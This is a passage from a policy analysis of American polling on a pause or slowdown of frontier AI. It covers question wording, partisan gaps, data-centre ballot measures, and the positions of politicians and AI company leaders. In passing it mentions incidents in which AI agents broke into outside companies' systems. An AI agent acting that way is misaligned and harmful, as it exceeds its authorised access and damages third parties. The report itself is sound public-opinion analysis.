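Neither result shows support for a full pause. Under the rules in Gallup's question, companies would keep building stronger systems, but more slowly. The question also mentioned data security, which could have attracted people who worry only about identity theft, and Gallup did not ask respondents which rules they wanted to keep. Fox's "careful approach" could mean little more than extra testing. Both polls offered a race as the alternative, so anyone who disliked that idea had to choose caution.

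The voters Fox polled also disagreed about who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28 per cent, followed by state governments with 26 per cent. Another 24 per cent chose Congress, which would have to pass any federal law to halt frontier AI, and 11 per cent chose the president.

Other polls refer more bluntly to China taking the lead. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites one in which 60 per cent of voters wanted the United States to slow AI down for safety, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that Change Research found majority support for stricter rules among 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

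In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone also answered the question on safety rules, at least 59 per cent of adults wanted both to stay ahead and to keep rules that slow development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, based on a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, also reports majority support for American leadership. When pollsters make people choose between leadership and safety, most choose safety.

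An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about the pace of AI development before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, though 50 per cent still preferred limits. This 14-point rise is about as large as the 13-point rise in support for a government pause that the Existential Risk Observatory measured after showing people news items about extinction. Neither survey had a control group, so both may exaggerate the effect. Still, a campaign about extinction would have to contend with an opposing message that may work just as well.

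Poll questions mention lost growth and delayed inventions less often. Verasight's 2024 question said that faster AI could make "our lives better and our economies richer", and respondents who leaned towards slowing down still outnumbered the others by about two to one. In the Harris poll that Axios reported in 2025, 77 per cent wanted companies to go slowly "even if that delays breakthroughs". Baby boomers were the most willing to wait, at 91 per cent compared with 63 per cent of millennials, although they presumably have the most to gain from a medical breakthrough in the next few years.

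But the question did not mention medicine, and polls on whether people would support a pause that delayed medical treatments are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because people expect the most from AI in medicine. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 57 per cent expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19 per cent for the economy. People who don't expect AI to make the country richer won't see lost growth as much of a sacrifice. A warning about delayed cancer drugs might lower support for a pause considerably more than a warning about lost growth.

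The table compares the questions for which percentages are available.

| Poll | What people could support | Cost named or implied | Chose caution (per cent) | Chose speed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Keeping safety and data security rules | Slower development | 80 | 9 |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Careful development | Falling behind countries like China | About 80 | About 20 |
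| Harris, 2025, in Axios | Companies going slowly | Delayed breakthroughs | 77 | 23 |
| September 2026, in Hashim and colleagues | Slowing AI down | China gets ahead | 60 | Not given |
| America's New Majority Project, older | Limits on AI development | China leads the world in AI | 50 | 33 |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slowing AI down | Worse lives and poorer economies than otherwise | 47 | 24 |

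In every question in the table, more people choose caution than the alternative, but the margin is smaller when the question makes the downsides clear. Some of that drop must come from the neutral options and from differences in the choices offered, so the table can't show how many percentage points each downside takes off support.

None of the six questions offers a complete halt or mentions the objection that America could give up its lead and be no safer. Even the question Hashim and colleagues cite describes a Chinese lead as a trade-off for making AI safe. A fair test would describe the drawbacks of a pause, the chance that it would fail, and the danger of continuing development.

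### Where AI ranks among public problems

The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in June 2025, and AI ranked low among their concerns.

AI still ranked low among American voters' concerns in September 2026, despite a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that AI came last of 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. Hashim and colleagues cite a ranking that put it 22nd, about level with crime. Crime has decided elections, so a low-ranked issue can still matter politically. But the low rankings fit Jain's finding that only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues.

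AI ranked higher in a more global survey. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). The time frame probably explains much of the difference. A person who can't pay this month's rent will put the cost of living first today, but may well expect AI to be a bigger problem by 2031. If so, AI could rise in the American rankings over time, even without a campaign.

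People who don't name AI as a top issue may still care about it. According to the Seismic Foundation, people expect AI to worsen almost everything they care about, including relationships, inequality and their children's chances of finding work. Someone who names jobs as the top issue may have AI in mind. That would give politicians a reason to act on AI and jobs, though not necessarily to halt frontier AI.

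*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that when the public gives an issue little weight, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy, and that the technology lobby would then probably win. On that view, Congress has little reason to act on a two-thirds majority for a pause while voters rank AI last of 13 issues.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

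In Quinnipiac's March survey, 77 per cent of those who would welcome a local data centre gave jobs as a reason and 53 per cent gave tax revenue. The voters who rejected data centres in November gave up some of both, so their votes are better evidence of firmness than any survey answer.

This opposition is evidence of concern about data centres' local effects, though, rather than of support for a pause. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Quinnipiac found that adults opposed a data centre in their community by 65 per cent to 24. Of those opponents, 72 per cent cited electricity costs, 64 per cent water and 41 per cent noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so opponents who feared superintelligence could not say so. Some people may have voted against a data centre because they could not vote on any other part of the AI industry.

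The benefits of blocking a data centre are also easier to see. A town that blocks one can expect to protect its water supply and avoid the noise, but someone who votes for a pause on frontier AI may never know whether it prevented anything. The local votes didn't halt any AI research either, since a company can build in the next county. If enough places refused data centres, a shortage of computing power might slow frontier AI, but hardly anyone seems to have voted for that reason.

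The results may also overstate national opposition to data centres, because measures probably reached the ballot mainly in places where opposition was already strong. In an Annenberg survey that offered a neutral option, 49 per cent opposed a local data centre, 21 per cent supported one and 30 per cent took neither side.

Democrats won both houses of Congress the same day. WilmerHale, a law firm, wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, but did not include extinction in that list. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups in favour of AI safety did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and strong legislation had become much more likely.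 Any such law would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Where politicians and company leaders stand

Few politicians have been willing to join Sanders. Before the election, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 whether they supported his call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None endorsed it and about half did not reply, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. Hardly anyone attacked it either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to doing so when he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

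The silence may not last. When Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres in late 2025, most of the Democrats whom reporters asked rejected it. Within a year, candidates of both parties were calling for moratoriums in their states, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centres. But voters' anger about data centres was much more visible than any demand for a pause on frontier AI, so a similar shift on Sanders' larger proposal is far from certain.

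President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. According to Hendrix, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to stay ahead, though he also said "we can put guardrails". Vice-President Vance said that companies building "Frankenstein" should stop, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, told them to slow down without asking for anyone's permission. Both wanted the companies to restrain themselves and resisted having the government impose restraint.

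Trump was responding to the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Altman later said that by "pacing" they did not mean "stopping". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The company leaders have backed a slowdown with some compulsory delays, which is well short of what Sanders wants.

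### Will support divide by party?

Many voters have no settled opinion about a pause, and people often take their views on unfamiliar policies from politicians they trust. If Trump keeps attacking a slowdown while Democrats embrace one, Republican voters may turn against it, and the broad majority in the polls could shrink to Democrats and some independents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggests that AI has divided people less than other issues partly because it is new and the parties have not yet established their positions.

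The table shows some of the party gaps since 2025. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in points.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| Fox News, January 2026 | AI use is moving too quickly | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Too little regulation | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Companies should slow down or stop | 68 | 41 | 27 |
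| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 82 | 59 | 23 |

The partisan gap appears to have more than doubled in 2026, but much of the difference between polls must come from their wording, because Annenberg had already found a gap of 24 points in the spring, months before the argument over a slowdown. The best comparison is between Fox in January and YouGov in October, since both asked registered voters almost the same question. Between those two polls, the gap grew from 10 to 23 points because Democrats became much more worried. Republicans did not become less worried, even though YouGov polled them about three weeks after Trump had rejected a slowdown. This is only suggestive, because the two polls came from different pollsters, but Republican worry would probably have fallen if Republicans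 were following Trump.

Other evidence gives some reason to expect support to keep crossing party lines. Almost two-thirds of Republicans backed the Sanders and Casar proposal when Data for Progress described it to them. In the Public First poll, 60 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's. Some Republican candidates have also broken with Trump, including Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, who said that "we must slow down development of AI".

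Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge on handling the issue. Two weeks later, Labow reports, AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error. The public as a whole is unlikely to follow Trump's lead on AI, since 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders do not say how many of them were Republicans).

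Among Republicans, support for a pause is less firm than concern about the speed of AI development. In Public First's poll, Trump voters favoured an outright pause over continuing to build by only 44 per cent to 40, while Harris voters favoured it by 58 to 28. Competition with China is the argument most likely to turn Trump voters against a pause. Labow reports that the parties give similar priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers, but differ more on competition with other countries. Even so, Change Research found in April that more Republicans wanted AI regulation than opposed it when told that it might let China take the lead. Nobody seems to have asked Republicans the same question about a pause.
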